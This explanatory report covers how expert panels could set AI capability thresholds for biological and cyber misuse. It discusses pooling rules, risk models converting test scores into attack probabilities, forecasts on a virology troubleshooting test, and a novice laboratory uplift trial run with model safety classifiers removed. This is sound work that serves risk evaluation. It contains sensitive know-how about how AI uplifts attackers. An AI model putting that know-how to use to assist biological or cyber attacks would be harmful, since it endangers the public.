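Biological design tools are AI systems trained on biological data that help design proteins or other biological agents. Sandbrink, who introduced the term, argued that language models mainly give more people access to existing capabilities, while design tools mainly raise the worst harm that a skilled group could cause. Participants at the Federation of American Scientists roundtable made the same distinction, which the Federation calls diffusion and amplification.

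The War on the Rocks writer considers the specialised tools crucial and doubts that slowing the leading chatbots would do much against biological threats. For one protein-design task, the share of designs that work in practice rose from about one in a thousand in 2022 to about half in 2025. Such progress lets a smaller team do the same work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years.

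Peppin and colleagues argue that the tools are held back by scarce data, contain little knowledge of physics and chemistry, and work well only for people with advanced skills. The jump in success rates suggests that some of these claims are out of date, though the War on the Rocks writer agrees that the tools can't invent viruses from scratch. Peppin and colleagues are therefore less worried than that writer, but they would focus on much the same models, since they recommend directing attention to models built for biology rather than to all general-purpose models.

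Chatbots may make the distinction less important. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a UK think tank, expects AI agents to run specialised tools for users and explain the results in ordinary language. If he is right, evaluators who test a threshold for novices using only a chatbot's own answers would miss part of what the system can do. A threshold based on the computing power used in training would also miss the specialised tools, because they need far less of it.

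### Should a precautionary line come before proof?

In 2023, Sandbrink described the risks as "still largely speculative" but thought it prudent to take measures to assess and reduce them. Ouagrham-Gormley objects to regulation as a first response because it often reflects fears more than data. She warns that restrictions could block beneficial medical uses, and says that several biosecurity projects after the attacks of 11 September 2001 were costly and ineffective. She wants bodies such as the US National Academies to study what working scientists can and can't do with AI.

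Waiting for data is a problem in this field because public proof may never arrive. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), governments and companies keep key evidence about attackers and their bottlenecks confidential, and the law often prohibits testing. Brent and McKelvey warned in the June 2025 version of their paper that the window for introducing better tests "may have already closed".

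But secrecy can't justify every precaution. If missing evidence never counts against a threshold, nothing could ever show that the threshold is too strict.

Much of this dispute disappears once people say what crossing the threshold would trigger. A mistaken threshold does little harm if it triggers more testing, and Sandbrink, Ouagrham-Gormley and Peppin and colleagues all want better evidence. A threshold that blocks a model's release needs stronger support because it could delay useful medicine. A facilitator who asks "should there be a precautionary threshold?" without naming the consequence will get a mix of answers about testing and answers about blocking release.

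### Positions within each profession

These views don't follow professional boundaries. Peppin and colleagues, who are among the best-known sceptics, mostly work at AI companies, AI research institutes and computer science departments. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, worries that AI will give intelligence to malicious but otherwise average people. Employers' commercial interests don't predict people's views either. Some of Peppin's group work for Cohere and Mistral, which sell language models, as Anthropic does.

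Biologists also disagree among themselves. The War on the Rocks writer criticises Claus Wilke and David Bellamy, who have experience in both AI and synthetic virus design, for being dismissive in a way that breeds complacency. That is an opponent's description, but people who have done similar laboratory work can evidently reach opposite conclusions.

Among biosecurity specialists, Ouagrham-Gormley thinks current assessments exaggerate the threat, while a Belfer Center report treats lower barriers, including AI's substitution for tacit knowledge, as the most immediate misuse risk. More than a dozen specialists spoke anonymously to 80,000 Hours for *What are experts in biosecurity worried about?*. One said AI "may really accelerate biorisk", and another said the field was in "the hype part" of the cycle. A panel with two members from each profession could therefore still lack one side of this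 disagreement.

### Two attempts to measure the disagreement

Experts disagreed widely about biological weapons before chatbots existed. *Assessing the Bioweapons Threat* (Boddie, Watson and colleagues, *Science*, 2015) reported on a Delphi study in which 59 US experts in fields such as biology, public health, defence and counterterrorism answered anonymously in two rounds. Boddie described "large disagreement" about the threat when she presented the results to a meeting of the Biological Weapons Convention (*Assessing the Biological Threat*, 2015). The experts' estimates of the chance that intelligence agencies would give usable warning of an attack were spread across a chart running from 5% to 75%.

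The panel did agree on some comparisons, rating use by a state significantly less likely than use by terrorists or other non-state groups. Members can agree on a ranking more easily than on a probability, because those who assign very different probabilities can still rank the threats the same way.

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, 80 experts and 89 superforecasters made forecasts about severe global risks. In a post written with the institute, Williams reports that the biological risk experts put the chance of human extinction from pathogens by 2100 at 1.01%, about 84 times the superforecasters' 0.012%. But the two groups gave fairly similar answers about specific routes to disaster, such as laboratory escapes and the use of biological weapons.

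Williams suggests that one or both groups may not have connected their overall estimates to their estimates for each route. Alternatively, the experts may have had routes in mind that the questions didn't cover. The data can't show which explanation is right. The largest gap is also the hardest to explain because the organisers collected the extinction estimates in surveys without reasons or team discussion. They feared that written reasons about extinction would themselves be hazardous.

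The 1.01% figure also comes from very few people. Only 14 of the 80 experts specialised in biological risk, 8 of them were graduate students, and 7 answered the final survey, so the median is one person's estimate. The organisers had recruited partly through groups that work on existential risk, so Williams warns against treating these experts as representative. The superforecasters built their record largely on short-run questions. The tournament ended before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and none of its questions covered how much a model would help an attacker, so neither figure can be used to set a capability threshold.

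The written reasons on other questions are more useful for a threshold panel. Forecasters disagreed about whether to count only confirmed, successful attacks or also attempts and suspected cases. Most counted only events that would have met the question's criteria, which gave a historical rate of zero for most types of attack. Including attempts gives a higher starting rate from the same history.

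### Definitions, facts, forecasts and values

| Kind of disagreement | Example | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Is communal knowledge a mix of specialisms or the shared practice of one team? | Rewording the question |
| Fact | Do more beginners succeed at a laboratory task with a model's advice? | A controlled trial |
| Forecast | Will automated laboratories replace manual skill during the 2030s? | Time, or early signs that both sides accept |
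| Value | How much evidence should there be before a restriction? | A decision by whoever sets the acceptable risk |

Most real disputes contain more than one of these. Peppin and colleagues cite estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the skills and materials for an attack, as evidence that the barriers are high. The War on the Rocks article says that tens of thousands of workers have the necessary hands-on skills, and treats this as a reason for vigilance. They might disagree about how many of those people could succeed, or only about how reassuring 30,000 is, and a more exact count would not show which.

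### Telling the kinds apart

A facilitator can start with conditional questions, which ask for an estimate on the assumption that some disputed claim is true. Suppose the claim is that a model's written advice is enough to get most beginners through the laboratory work. If a member gives this claim a probability of $q$, and expects $s_1$ successful attacks per 1,000 groups if it is true and $s_0$ if it is false, the member's overall estimate should be

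$$s = q\,s_1 + (1-q)\,s_0$$

Here are the invented answers of three members.

| Member | Chance that advice is enough | Successes per 1,000 if it is | Successes per 1,000 if it isn't | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 70% | 40 | 2 | 28.6 |
| Ben | 10% | 40 | 2 | 5.8 |
| Carla | 70% | 5 | 2 | 4.1 |

Ben and Carla give similar overall numbers, which differ from Ana's, but they do so for different reasons. Ben disagrees with Ana only about laboratory skill. Carla agrees with Ana about laboratory skill but thinks that delivery stops nearly everyone. If a trial showed that written advice was enough, Ben would move to 40 and join Ana, while Carla would move to 5. The panel would lose its apparent majority even though everyone had acted reasonably.

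Williams recommends conditional questions because the tournament asked for all-things-considered forecasts, which meant participants also had to guess which policies governments would adopt. If one member of a threshold panel assumes that all suppliers will screen every DNA order and another assumes that few will, their overall forecasts can differ even if they agree about the biology.

The facilitator should next ask each member to write down, before any results arrive, which observation would change their estimate and by how much. The observation has to be specific, for example that beginners with a named model complete a harmless laboratory task three times as often as beginners without it. Otherwise a worried member can dismiss a reassuring result by saying that newer models are better, and a sceptic can dismiss an alarming one by saying that the task was too easy.

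The answers are informative even if nobody runs the trial. Carla would hardly change her mind after a laboratory result, and asking why would reveal her view about delivery. A member who says that no result could matter may be using a word differently from the others or expressing a view about precaution. A member who would be convinced only by a real attack has set a standard of proof that no responsible experiment could meet. The facilitator should record this as a position on how much danger to accept while waiting for proof.

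Separate votes on risk and tolerance help show which disagreements are about values. Each member first estimates how many groups in 1,000 would succeed with the model, then votes privately on how many successes would justify stronger safeguards. Suppose Dev estimates 20 and would act at 5, Eve estimates 4 and would act at 1, and Finn estimates 4 and would act at 10. Dev and Eve both vote that the model has crossed the threshold, and Finn votes that it hasn't. Eve and Finn disagree because they tolerate different levels of risk, and more biological evidence would not resolve that.

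Members should vote on tolerances before they see the group's risk estimates. Otherwise someone who wants a particular model released can pick a tolerance just above the estimate. The panel's tolerances are only advice to whoever has the authority to decide.

### When an agreed sentence hides a disagreement

In Boddie's panel, 51 of the 59 experts said there is a "red line" for research that studies the characteristics of biological threats, but few defined it. One could truthfully report that 86% of the experts supported a red line, even though there may have been no single line that most of them would have supported.

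The two sides of the dispute over tacit knowledge could agree on a statement as vague as "AI could increase biological risk." Brent and McKelvey would presumably accept it, as would Peppin and colleagues, who call it irresponsible to dismiss the possibility, and Ouagrham-Gormley, who says she isn't suggesting that AI is benign. They disagree about how much AI could increase the risk, for whom and how soon, and a threshold has to specify all three.

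A panel's label for its agreement can also hide differences. For *Improving governance in the age of synthetic biology*, Sabra, Frieß and colleagues (2026) consulted 13 experts in a Delphi study and used "tendential consensus" to mean a shared understanding short of unanimity. The term is reasonable if the report also shows how answers were distributed and whether the dissenters were the only specialists on that point.

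A convener can test whether panel members understand an agreed sentence the same way by writing short descriptions of perhaps six imaginary models and asking each member, privately, which models cross the threshold. If the members disagree, the disputed cases show which word needs clarifying. This takes less than an hour and is probably worth doing before any panel announces a consensus.

### When to publish two lines or none

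A panel should publish two thresholds when its members can trace their disagreement to a stated assumption and each side can name a usable threshold. For example, members might disagree about whether written advice is enough for beginners. If it is, a model would cross the threshold when it gives reliable written troubleshooting. If manual skill still matters, the model would cross it only when it can direct laboratory robots. The panel should also state what observation would lead it to drop each threshold.

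A panel can also use two thresholds to represent two levels of risk tolerance. If members agree about the risk but not about how much to accept, the panel can state which capability corresponds to 1 success in 1,000 and which to 10 in 1,000, and leave the choice to a regulator or another accountable body. Separate thresholds for novices and skilled groups cover two different dangers, so a panel may need both even if its members agree about everything.

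The drawback is that a developer can adopt whichever line suits it. A body with the authority to choose should therefore say in advance which line applies until the evidence improves. Averaging the two lines would be worse, because there may be no panel member who thinks the danger really changes halfway between written troubleshooting and robot control.

Publishing no threshold is the honest choice if panel members still interpret the question differently, if none of them knows the stage that matters most, or if the plausible thresholds range from capabilities that models already have to ones they may never have. The panel can still publish its members' separate estimates, their reasons, and the experiment that would most narrow the range. Developers will keep releasing models in the meantime, so someone still has to choose an interim rule, and should present it as a policy decision, not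 as the experts' finding.

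## Combining the answers and drawing the line

To publish one threshold, a panel usually has to combine several estimates into one number, using a formula called a pooling rule. When the estimates are far apart, the choice of rule can decide the outcome by itself.

Suppose a regulator tolerates a 1% chance per year of a successful attack. Five panel members estimate what the chance would be if a developer released a certain model, and they answer 0.005%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% and 10%.

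### Four pooling rules

The mean is the sum of the answers divided by five, or 2.28%. The median is the middle answer, 0.3%. For the geometric mean, the convener multiplies the answers together and takes the fifth root, which in percentages gives

$$\sqrt[5]{0.005 \times 0.1 \times 0.3 \times 1 \times 10} \approx 0.27$$

A performance-weighted average gives more weight to members who did better on earlier questions. If the members had earned weights of 10%, 30%, 40%, 15% and 5% on Cooke's seed questions, the result would be 0.80%.

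| Pooling rule | Result | Above the 1% tolerance? | Assumption behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.28% | Yes | Each member is equally likely to be right |
| Median | 0.3% | No | Extreme answers are probably mistakes |
| Geometric mean | 0.27% | No | Members are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low |
| Performance-weighted average | 0.80% | No | Skill on past questions carries over to this one |

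The case for the mean is that a small chance of a large risk matters. If there is a one-in-five chance that the true figure is 10%, that possibility alone adds 2 percentage points to the mean. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) also supports weighted means by citing a theorem that they are the only rules that keep the members' answer when everyone agrees and calculate the pooled chance of an event only from the members' chances for that event.

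The drawback of averaging is that one person can decide the result. The 10% answer makes up 88% of the total. If that member had said 3.5%, the mean would have been 0.98% and the model would have passed. The panel's answers are also far apart, with the highest 2,000 times the lowest. According to the same textbook, Weerahandi and Zidek showed for a simple case that averaging works badly when experts' estimates are far apart, as early estimates of climate change were.

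Using the median protects the panel's result against a typing error, or against a member who exaggerates to get a strict threshold. The highest answer could rise from 10% to 100% without changing the median. But a warning from the only member who had seen an unreleased model would have just as little effect.

Experts plausibly misjudge the probability of rare events by a factor rather than by a fixed amount, which favours the geometric mean. But the geometric mean is as sensitive to very low answers as the mean is to very high ones. If the lowest answer were 0.00005% instead of 0.005%, the mean would barely change, but the geometric mean would fall to 0.11%. A single answer of zero makes the result zero, so the convener has to replace it with some small number, and the choice of that number affects the result.

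Researchers often apply the geometric mean to odds instead of probabilities, a method called logarithmic pooling. This makes little difference when probabilities are small, and gives 0.28% here. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) illustrates the method's appeal with two experts who look for a monster under different beds. A plain average gives only a 49.98% chance that the monster is under the third bed, which neither expert has checked, while logarithmic pooling can give a much higher probability. This is a good argument for the method when panel members hold different pieces of evidence, but it is weaker for a biology panel whose members have mostly read the same few trials.

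Performance weights usually require known outcomes, and *A Consensual Linear Opinion Pool* (2012) notes that these may not be available in time. The weights can affect the result as much as the answers do. If five percentage points of weight moved from the member who said 0.3% to the member who said 10%, the average would rise from 0.80% to 1.29%.

Simulations can't settle which rule is best, because the programmer has to choose what kind of errors the experts make. *An Empirical Comparison of Algorithms for Aggregating Expert Predictions* (2012) describes a simulation by Ng and Abramson in which a weighted average did best. They had scattered the simulated experts' beliefs in a bell curve around the true probability, and nobody knows whether real experts' errors about biological attacks are distributed that way.

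The convener should choose the rule for combining estimates before seeing any of them, and should publish the individual estimates with the result. If the decision concerns expected harm, the mean is probably the best choice, as long as the member who gave the highest estimate can defend it in discussion. The median fairly describes what a typical member thinks, but a regulator may reasonably care about more than that.

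### From a tolerated risk to a test score

A pooled estimate can show whether one model is too risky. To set a capability threshold in advance, someone has to work backwards from the highest risk considered tolerable to the level of capability that would produce it.

Koessler and colleagues describe a process in which a regulator or company first defines a risk threshold. Analysts then build a risk model, which traces how an AI system's capabilities could lead to harm. Finally, they identify the capabilities at which the risk would exceed the threshold. When the paper was written in 2024, companies mostly seemed to consider whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, but not how likely that was, which can make a threshold too strict.

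The result has to be something an evaluator can measure. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends pairing each threshold on a measurable sign of risk, such as a test score, with a required level of safeguards, and using a risk model to connect both to the tolerated risk. Some developers specify much less. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises a framework that names two biology benchmarks but doesn't say what score on them would be concerning.

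An invented case shows the arithmetic. A regulator tolerates $T = 0.001$ successful attacks a year, or one in a thousand years. The panel estimates $N = 0.2$ serious attempts a year and a success rate without AI of $p_0 = 0.003$, the product of the four stages in the earlier example. If AI changes only the success rate, the largest uplift the regulator can permit is

$$u_{\max} = \frac{T}{N \times p_0} = \frac{0.001}{0.2 \times 0.003} \approx 1.67$$

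The panel then judges that a model scoring 75% on a certain test would multiply attackers' success rate by 1.67, and one scoring 90% would multiply it by 3.33. The capability threshold is therefore a score of 75%.

If the panel halves its estimate of attempts to 0.1 a year, the permitted uplift doubles to 3.33 and the threshold moves to 90%. This happens without any change in the panel's views on biology or the test, and the biologists on the panel have little basis for estimating the number of attempts. If the panel instead doubles its estimate to 0.4, the expected rate without any AI is 0.0012 a year, which already exceeds the tolerance, so no threshold, however low, would keep the risk within it.

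The result also depends on whether the risk threshold limits total risk or only the increase that AI causes. Koessler and colleagues usually prefer to limit the increase. If the regulator tolerated an increase of 0.001 a year, the permitted uplift would be 2.67 instead of 1.67. On a straight line between the panel's two points, an uplift of 2.67 corresponds to a score of 84%.

The regulator also has to say which scenarios the limit covers. US regulators once allowed a risk of 30 in a million for each of three dangers from a rocket launch, then replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together. Anyone who applied the combined limit to each danger separately would have allowed about three times the intended risk. A panel on AI risk could easily make the same mistake by comparing the risk from one type of attacker with a limit meant for all biological attacks.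 A limit can also cover too short a period. A 12-month limit fits a company's planning cycle, but a biological weapon might take several years to develop.

The way a developer releases a model can also change the threshold. Anterola and colleagues multiply the harm from AI by a factor that depends on how the model is released. They set the factor at 1 for a public interface, lower for restricted access, and possibly higher for a model that anyone can download and modify. If only half the attackers in the example could access the model, the permitted uplift would be 2.33 and the threshold would be a score of about 81%.

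Because the estimates are so unreliable, Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform capability thresholds without determining them. A company might keep a capability threshold that looks too lax if the capability has large benefits or if it has good reason to distrust the estimate. This is sensible, but it also makes it easy for a company to dismiss an inconvenient result. One remedy they suggest is having different assessors estimate different stages of an attack, which makes it harder for anyone to aim for a particular total.

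### SaferAI's pilot with cybersecurity experts

The panel's conversion of scores into uplift in the example above was made up. The research organisation SaferAI tried to obtain a real one in the cybersecurity pilot described earlier.

Murray and colleagues chose the Cybench exercises partly because the difficulty of each is measured by how long the fastest human team took to solve it. Their five exercises ranged from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. The best models of late 2024 could reliably solve only exercises that took people up to about 10 or 30 minutes, depending on the evaluation. The experts assumed that the criminal group had already completed the earlier stages of an attack on a large company and could use the model freely.

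The experts came from think tanks, universities, research laboratories and government. After the departures and exclusions, only five experts' answers remain for the three hardest exercises. The table shows the final estimates of the group's chance, in percent, of creating working malware, depending on the hardest exercise the model could solve.

| Fastest human team | Group A | Group B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
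| 7 minutes | 28, 29, 28, 28 | 25.5, 30, 25.5 | 28 |
| 42 minutes | 45, 41, 35, 45 | 27, 28, 28 | 36 |
| 123 minutes | 40, 32, 45 | 30, 30 | 35 |
| 244 minutes | 60, 55, 60 | 33, 33 | 48 |
| 330 minutes | 70, 70, 75 | 38, 38 | 58 |

For the hardest exercise, the mean is 58%, but nobody answered between 38% and 70%. The median is 70% only because three of the five experts happened to be in group A. If one of them had been in group B and adopted its view, the median would have been 38%.

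The difference is large enough to affect a threshold. Group A expected the most capable model to multiply the 25% baseline success rate by 2.9, while group B expected it to multiply the rate by 1.5. If the permitted uplift were 1.67, the model would cross the line by group A's estimate but not by group B's.

Both groups accepted the same test results. Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited technical skill, so a model that can solve hard problems would help them a lot. Group B argued that the exercises are isolated puzzles, while real malware development involves many connected problems, and that few criminals know how to use a model well. Murray and colleagues conclude that more exercises of this kind won't resolve the dispute. They recommend tests closer to the real task, such as uplift studies.

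Discussion seems to have made each group more uniform without bringing the two groups closer. On the 244-minute exercise, the gap between the groups' averages grew from 18 to 25 percentage points after the members talked. One member of group A went from 40% to 55%. With so few people, this could be chance, and the member may have heard a good argument.

Other features of the pilot could have affected the estimates. The experts saw the exercises in order of difficulty, and some said this pushed them to raise their estimate each time. They asked how strong the company's defences were, how long the attackers had, and whether the model could solve an exercise every time or only once. Some also doubted the use of time to measure difficulty, since an exercise can take a long time because it is tedious rather than hard.

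A larger study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), built models of nine kinds of cyberattack. Nine experts gave two rounds of estimates for one of these models. They disagreed more as the benchmark tasks became harder, and more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Language models simulating experts also produced estimates. Their probabilities closely matched the experts', but their estimates of quantities were often lower, with narrower ranges. The narrower ranges are a reason for caution, because a cheap simulated panel could look more certain than the experts it replaces.

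In seven of the nine scenarios, the risk was higher with the AI systems of the time than without AI, and higher still with systems that could reliably complete every benchmark task. The team advises against using the exact numbers for decisions, but hopes that publishing them will show experts where they disagree, as the pilot had already done with five people.

### Righetti's model of bioterrorism

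Luca Righetti's report for the Centre for the Governance of AI gives the most complete conversion of test results into risk in biology. It covers one scenario, in which up to five people, acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation, start an epidemic that kills more than 10,000.

Righetti multiplies six numbers:

- how many people have the necessary resources
- what share of them could do the laboratory work
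- what share could overcome the practical obstacles, including detection
- what share would try in a given year
- how likely a release would be to start an epidemic
- how many people an epidemic would kill

He estimates the first four separately for people with laboratory-based biology PhDs, people with science or engineering degrees, and everyone else.

He defines the capabilities by results that a study could produce. An "AI Lab Coach" raises the share of science and engineering graduates who can complete a demanding laboratory task by 10 percentage points in a randomised trial. An "AI Ops Coach" helps graduates write attack plans that a panel of national security judges rates as satisfactory. These definitions are much more precise than "meaningful assistance", and a developer could tell whether a model had met either one.

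| | Without these capabilities | With both |
|---|---|---|
| People able to carry out the technical work | 89,000 (23,000 to 405,000) | 981,000 (206,000 to 4.9 million) |
| Chance of such an epidemic per year | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| Deaths per year, averaged over good and bad years | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |
| Reviewers' estimate of the yearly chance | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) |

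The ranges are 90% intervals, and the figures with AI assume no new safeguards. Righetti values the 12,000 additional deaths at about $100 billion a year. He estimates about 50,000 deaths a year if AI could also help identify dangerous viruses.

In the model, the number of capable people grows elevenfold but the risk grows only sevenfold, because biology PhDs are the most likely to try and AI helps them less, as many can already do the work. Assuming that risk rises in proportion to the number of capable people would therefore overstate the increase.

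The share of people who would try is the weakest part of the model. Righetti estimated about 0.01 attempts a year per million science and engineering graduates from past cases of people seeking weapons of mass destruction, and about 0.1 from attempts to assassinate US presidents. He chose 0.03, close to the geometric mean of the two, with a range from 0.003 to 0.3. Righetti was combining his own estimates, but a convener pooling a panel's answers has to make the same kind of choice.

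Righetti then assumed that capable AI would double this share for everyone except the PhDs, because more people would think an attempt worthwhile. This is plausible, but a trial of laboratory skill can't test it. Multiplying his central values without the doubling gives a yearly risk with AI that is about 40% lower.

The factors also reinforce one another. When Righetti raised only the graduates' laboratory success rate, to 10%, the estimate was fewer than 10,000 deaths a year. Raising only their willingness to try, to one per million, gave fewer than 33,000. With both changes, the estimate exceeded 100,000. A threshold based on laboratory skill could therefore be too lax if the same AI model also makes more people willing to try.

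The 11 reviewers gave estimates broadly similar to Righetti's, but they had read an earlier draft with his figures, which he acknowledges may have anchored them. He advised them to spend about five hours on their forecasts and let them revise after seeing a summary of the group's answers. For some of the model's inputs, different reviewers gave ranges that didn't overlap.

He combined their ranges by taking the median of the 5th percentiles and the median of the 95th percentiles, which can hide such disagreement. Suppose five reviewers expect 0.1 to 1, 0.5 to 3, 1 to 5, 2 to 20, and 30 to 200 successes per 1,000 groups. The combined range is 1 to 5, which leaves out everything the most worried reviewer thinks likely. If the convener instead treated each reviewer as equally likely to be right, the range would be roughly 0.2 to 110.

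The death figures involve a similar choice, between the median and the mean. The baseline of 2,000 a year is the median of Righetti's simulated results, but a few very deadly outcomes pull the mean far above it. If the results follow a log-normal curve, which is often used for quantities that vary by multiples, a range as wide as his implies a mean about four times the median. Anyone comparing his figures with a limit on expected deaths would need the mean.

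Righetti concludes that a model with both capabilities would justify targeted safeguards but not an overreaction. His estimates support at least the need for safeguards, and since he leaves out larger groups and states, the total biological risk should be higher. The estimates are less useful for drawing a precise line. If a regulator tolerated a 1% yearly risk from this scenario, the model would be right at the limit on Righetti's central estimate and well below it on the reviewers'.

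### Between the score and the harm

A panel can judge only a few test scores, so someone has to estimate the uplift at other scores. In the invented case, a straight line between the panel's two estimates gives an uplift of 2.5 for a score of 82.5%. But the true uplift might hardly change until a model can solve one decisive problem, and then jump. The panel gave no estimate for scores of 95% or higher, so any figure for 95% is an extrapolation.

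SaferAI's pilot has the same weakness. Murray and colleagues drew a smooth curve through their five exercises and said it showed only a general trend, but also suggested using the results for indicative estimates about future models. They had left out the few harder exercises, including one that took the fastest team 24 hours, because these had less to do with malware. The experts were also imagining abilities that no model had at the time. Models have since completed entire simulated network attacks, so a new panel could judge some of those abilities from experience.

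Extrapolation becomes impossible when a test is saturated, meaning that models already get nearly everything right. Three models might all score 98% yet differ greatly in how much they would help an attacker. A high score then shows only that a model has at least the ability the test measures. A low score would still be reassuring, but new models rarely get one. Many of the quick biology tests that developers use are already saturated. A panel should therefore choose a test that leaves plenty of room above its line, and name a harder test to use when models approach the top score.

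Publishing a single number often hides the panel's uncertainty. Righetti writes in the abstract that the yearly risk might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, and mentions high uncertainty without giving the ranges. A reader who sees only those two numbers won't know that the top of the baseline range, 1.4%, is above the central estimate with AI. But the sevenfold ratio is less uncertain than either number alone, because anyone who doubles the estimate of how many people would try has to double it in both cases, so the overlap doesn't mean that AI makes no difference.

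Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, propose a way to keep the uncertainty in experts' answers when combining them. Each expert gives a most likely value and a range for every part of the risk model. A computer repeatedly draws random values from each expert's answers, calculates the risk each time and combines the results, so disagreement between experts widens the final range. An analyst could then say, for example, that above a certain score there is a 90% chance that expected yearly damage exceeds $1 billion. Murray, Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that there is little data with which to check such models, so the 90% would still describe the experts' beliefs.

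To apply the same approach to the invented threshold, suppose the panel's best estimate is still 0.2 attempts a year, but with a 90% range from 0.02 to 2 on a log-normal curve. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the panel is certain about everything else. The chance that the true risk exceeds the regulator's tolerance is then 36% without AI, 50% for a model that scores 75%, and 69% for a model that scores 90%. The panel therefore thinks a model at the 75% threshold is as likely as not to be over the limit, although the published threshold would look like the boundary between safe and unsafe models. A regulator who wanted at most a 10% chance of exceeding the tolerance couldn't achieve it with any threshold, because the chance is already 36% without AI, and would have to reduce the risk in some other way.

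## How panel judgments have compared with results

A panel's range, however wide and honest, describes only what the panel believes. Researchers have no AI-assisted biological attack to compare it with, so they have checked forecasts of smaller things. Two of these forecasts can now be compared with results. AI models matched leading virologists on a written test years earlier than most experts had predicted, but they helped beginners in a laboratory much less than experts had predicted.

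### Forecasts of a written test

In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters how likely a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people was in 2028. They recruited the experts from top molecular biology laboratories, a research consortium for engineering biology, workshops on AI and biosecurity, and think tanks. The superforecasters had done well in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 27 of the 46 experts reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. This mix suits the question, although people who attend workshops on AI and biosecurity probably worry about the subject more than the average biologist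 does.

The median expert put the risk for the year at 0.3%. The researchers described 13 abilities that AI models might gain and asked how the estimate would change if evaluators found each one in early 2026. If a model matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, the median rose to 1.5%. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

SecureBio built this test to measure how well AI models can give the troubleshooting advice that virologists normally get from colleagues. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists contributed more than 500 questions about experiments that had gone wrong or needed a next step. Other experts reviewed each question without knowing who had written it, and SecureBio dropped any that non-experts could answer by searching the web. Of the 322 questions left, 221 include an image. SecureBio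 excluded the material it considered most hazardous, and laboratories routinely use the remaining techniques for ordinary research.

SecureBio gave each virologist questions from the areas in which they claimed expertise, and the virologists averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the virologists on the questions each had been given. The human score is low partly because the test counts an answer as correct if it matches what a few virologists agreed on, and a single specialist evidently often disagrees with that consensus, even in their own field. This is relevant to any panel that would rely on two or three virologists to assess one stage of an attack.

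Most of the forecasters thought no model would match the top team until after 2030. The researchers worked with SecureBio to measure how well teams did, and found that o3 had already matched the top team by April 2025. They think models have probably also met another of the 13 conditions, strong answers to long written questions about biological threats. Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, compared models released between November 2022 and April 2025 and found that the best score on the test's text-only questions had more than quadrupled. Even SecureBio was surprised to find that a model released in February 2024 had beaten the median virologist.

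Some of the forecasters' error may have come from misjudging how well the virologists would score. The researchers measured the teams only after collecting the forecasts, so forecasters had to guess the virologists' score as well as the pace of AI. Someone who expected the top team to get 80% would have given too late a date even with a perfect forecast of o3's score. It's also unclear how closely o3 matched the virologists. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that later models score 55% to 61% and describes this as on a par with teams of top virologists. That is hard to reconcile with o3 matching them at about 44%, unless the comparisons used different teams or questions.

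Events should come before a well-calibrated forecaster's median date half the time, so one early event doesn't prove bad calibration. A median date that is off by more than five years is a worse sign. But all 68 people were forecasting the same event, so their errors are closer to one mistake than to 68 independent ones.

Taken literally, the experts' answers imply that the yearly risk is now 1.5%, because the condition has come true. But an expert who expected no model to pass the test until 2035 probably imagined that passing would take a far more capable model than o3. Now that o3 has passed, that expert could reasonably decide that passing means less than they had thought.

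Another answer suggests that the experts had inferred a lot from the test. They put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to produce a live virus in the laboratory, slightly below the 1.5% they gave for good answers on the test. The difference could easily be noise, but one would expect laboratory success to raise their estimate much more than test answers. They thought that closed models, protection against misuse and compulsory checks on DNA orders would together reduce the 1.25% risk to 0.4%.

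### A trial with beginners

In the summer of 2025, the non-profit Active Site tested whether models that do well on such exams can help beginners in a real laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the study in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly divided 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, into two groups. One group could use the internet, with AI tools blocked. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block hazardous requests.

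All participants had four hours of training in how to use language models. They then had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory, where staff told them what to produce but not how. Three core tasks, which used a low-risk virus that can't replicate by itself, together resembled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff who didn't know which group a sample came from assessed the results.

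The main measure was the share of people who completed all three core tasks. In the internet group, 5 of 76 people did so (6.6%), compared with 4 of 77 in the group with models (5.2%).

The trial had too few successes to estimate relative uplift precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the groups' success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have more than doubled the success rate or cut it by three-quarters. The trial is more informative about the absolute difference, for which a rough 95% interval runs from 10 percentage points worse with models to 7 points better. Mid-2025 models therefore seem to have fallen short of the 10-point gain that Righetti required of an "AI Lab Coach", at least with these participants and tasks.

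Models did seem to help with parts of the work. In Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the group with models did better on four of five tasks. In growing cells, for example, 69% succeeded with models and 55% without. Hong and colleagues also pooled all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that models multiply success on a typical task by about 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

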